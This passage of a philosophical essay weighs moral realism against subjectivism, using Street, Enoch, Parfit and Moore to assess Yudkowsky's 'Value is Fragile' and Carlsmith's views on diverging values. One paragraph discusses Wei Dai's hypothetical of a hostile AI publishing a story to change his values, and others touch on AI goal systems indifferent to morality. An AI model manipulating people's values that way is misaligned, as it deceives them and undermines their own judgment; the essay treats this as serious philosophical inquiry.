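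The evolutionary explanation also doesn't favour adding up the moments. Someone who thinks that a million repetitions are a million times as good as one relies on the judgment that each pleasant experience is good. Natural selection explains our fondness for pleasure at least as easily as our dislike of monotony, so if a judgment's origin discredits it, this discredits both judgments. A reader whom Street persuades will give up realism but keep the judgment about repetition, so the loss remains as large as before by the standards people actually have.

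### What realists can reply

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch replies by looking for something that would explain why our judgments match the truth. He assumes that survival is usually good. If so, since natural selection pushed our ancestors towards judgments that helped them survive, those judgments tended to favour something good, even though nobody had to perceive its goodness. Critics object that Enoch assumes a truth about value in order to defend our knowledge of such truths, but his assumption is modest and almost everyone shares it.

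However, Enoch's explanation provides little support for the judgment about repetition. If survival is good, we can trust our liking for novelty in situations where novelty helps people survive. This makes novelty good as a means, like the berries the bored animal finds. In a future that replays one experience in perfect safety, novelty would not help anyone survive. The explanation would cover this case if we also assumed that variety is good in itself, but that is the point in dispute.

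The realist might also reply that evolution creates no new problem, whether or not variety is good in itself. If it is, evolution has left us with a true belief, and if it isn't, our belief was false anyway. But this reply doesn't help us tell whether the belief is true, which is what we wanted to know.

Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that natural selection gave us a general ability to respond to reasons, much as it gave giraffes long necks. Such an ability can help us solve problems far beyond those that first made it useful. Our ancestors benefited from counting small numbers of things, but we can now prove that there are infinitely many primes. We may likewise discover by reasoning that a stranger's pain matters as much as a cousin's, although evolution made us care more about cousins.

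This reply is more promising than Enoch's because it applies to judgments on any subject, provided that we reach them by reasoning. The judgment about repetition doesn't seem to meet that condition very well. MacAskill reasons carefully about what follows if we prefer a varied world to a uniform one, but he starts from the preference. We can test that preference by seeing what else it implies. The results are mixed, since he feels only weakly that varied tortures are worse than identical ones.

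Realists also have an answer about pain that they can't give about repetition. Street argues that they can't explain why pain is bad. Realists such as Parfit can reply that a sensation is bad partly because the person who has it dislikes it, and that this is true whatever anyone *judges* about pain. But nobody in the repetitive future dislikes anything, because the mind that replays its best moment never tires of it.

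Moore considered how feelings influence judgments of value, though not in response to an evolutionary argument. In *Metaphysical Ethics*, he was willing to admit that we would never have thought one thing better than another if we hadn't felt or wanted differently about them. He called this "only a causal connection". Similarly, trees don't depend on our senses, even though we would know nothing about them without senses.

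Moore also made an argument against philosophers who based ethics on the will, and it is a problem for realists too. If being good is different from being wanted, then wanting a thing can at most be a sign that it is good. To show that the sign is reliable, he argued, we would first have to establish independently that many things are good. A realist who relies on her horror of repetition likewise needs some other way to check that the horror indicates a real lack of value, and I can't see what it would be. She may still be right that variety is valuable, but neither Enoch nor Parfit gives her much reason to be confident that it is.

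### Yudkowsky's own view of morality

Yudkowsky thinks that boredom is an accident of evolution, but he doesn't conclude that novelty is good merely because we like it. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, he explained that he takes "morality" to be the name of a particular subject. It covers what is fair, just, life-preserving, happiness-creating and so on, together with whatever these starting values would become if we knew more and reflected better. On his view, claims about this subject can be true. He was replying to a commenter who thought moral realism was nonsense, and he suggested that someone with exactly the same beliefs as the commenter might still call themselves a moral realist. But he thinks most possible minds would take no interest in morality. A machine that makes paperclips may have no false beliefs about morality and simply not care about it.

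Human values settle what Yudkowsky means by "good", roughly as people decided what "metre" refers to. A mountain on an uninhabited planet would be just as high if nobody had ever measured anything, and a future without novelty may likewise fail to be good wherever it is and whatever its inhabitants want. He can therefore agree with Moore that its inhabitants' approval wouldn't improve it. But he thinks morality was never about some transcendental quality that compels every agent to pursue it. Street would probably classify him as an anti-realist, because she applies that label to any view on which the truth about value depends on the attitudes we would have after reflection.

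Wei Dai tested the view with a case in which a hostile AI publishes a story that inspires him to change his values. He asked what would be wrong with this if his own way of revising his values had produced the change. Yudkowsky answered that the story might have deceived Dai, or shown him one unlikely possibility as if it were typical. Even if the story did neither, he said, something would have gone wrong if nearly all the other people Dai might have become would regard the new version of him as alien and worthless. A simple subjectivist, who thinks that whatever a person now approves of is good, would have no objection once his own values had changed.

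Wei Dai was not satisfied, because he was uncertain about which moral premises to accept, not just about what follows from them. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how likely it is that people's ways of revising their values are compatible. Another commenter thought it very likely that people have different moral preferences. If people's values don't converge as they learn and reflect, "good" may refer to different things when different people say it. Yudkowsky saw no problem with the exact content of morality depending on facts he hadn't yet learned.

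His position also explains his remark that a criterion for improving on human morals would exist only in our brains, which makes him sound like a subjectivist. In *Value is Fragile*, the remark is about where the criterion is physically represented. He argues that valuable things come to exist because some goal system values them and acts to create them, so if no mind represents our values, nothing will produce what we value. A realist can accept all of this, because the claim that a good future needs minds who care about it concerns what causes that future, not what makes it good.

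### Slightly different standards

The choice between realism and subjectivism matters more when people's values diverge. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's point that when you have a wrong belief, reality "hits back" at your predictions, whereas nothing similar corrects a choice of goals. If anti-realism is true, an agent trying to resolve conflicts among its values has only coherence and its starting point to guide it. Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to distrust the values of AI systems, and Carlsmith asks which part of the argument doesn't also apply to humans.

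Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only the least possible suffering. They agree about many everyday choices, but if they could remake the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith adds that classical utilitarians might themselves divide over slightly different conceptions of pleasure, each group finding the others' ideal almost worthless. He follows this reasoning until a person can trust only her own values, and only those she has right now. He doesn't endorse that conclusion, because he thinks a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips.

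Suppose ten people have slightly different standards of value, all of them fragile. If subjectivism is true, a future that is nearly perfect by one person's standard may be nearly worthless by the other nine standards, and nobody is mistaken. If realism is true, at most one of the ten standards is exactly right, so most of these apparent losses aren't real. But all ten may be wrong, and then they could agree to create a future that satisfies everyone and has almost no value.

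A realist may hope that reflection would lead all ten to the truth. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky and his friends who accept endless bliss might come to agree "in the light of Reason", but he calls such strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, he associates the hope with realists who trust a sufficiently intelligent mind to discover what is good. Non-naturalist realists, who hold as Moore did that facts about value are not natural facts, have particular difficulty justifying that trust. As Street defines their view, these facts play no role in causal explanations. Someone who mistakes a cliff for a gentle slope will soon discover the error, but if Street is right about what non-naturalism implies, the worthlessness of a future can't affect the mind that creates it.

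### Knowing what is good and pursuing it

Moore's realism doesn't imply that a superintelligence would change its goals if it worked out that its favourite future was worthless. *Value is Fragile* mentions an objector who thinks it would notice that its goals were wrong and rewrite them. In *Metaphysical Ethics*, Moore observed that we hardly ever think a thing good without also having some special feeling or desire towards it, but he denied that this is always true. A person with severe depression may know that seeing her friends would be good and feel no inclination to see them. Another kind of mind could routinely recognise that something is good without wanting it.

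According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many later philosophers disagreed with Moore about this, holding that nobody sincerely judges a thing good without at least some motivation to pursue it. Most of them were non-cognitivists, who think, as Stevenson did, that such judgments express attitudes. But a realist can agree with them about motivation by holding that truths about value, unlike other truths, motivate anyone who accepts them.

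Even if sincerely judging something to be good always involves some desire for it, that wouldn't guarantee that an intelligent mind pursues the good. A mind with no desire for variety wouldn't have sincerely judged variety to be good, however accurately it could predict what humans say on the subject, but it wouldn't follow that every intelligent mind makes that judgment. Ord, who took realism seriously, was sure that for any philosophical claim there are very smart possible beings who don't believe it. A mind that did accept the value of variety might also want it only a little, and want something else far more.
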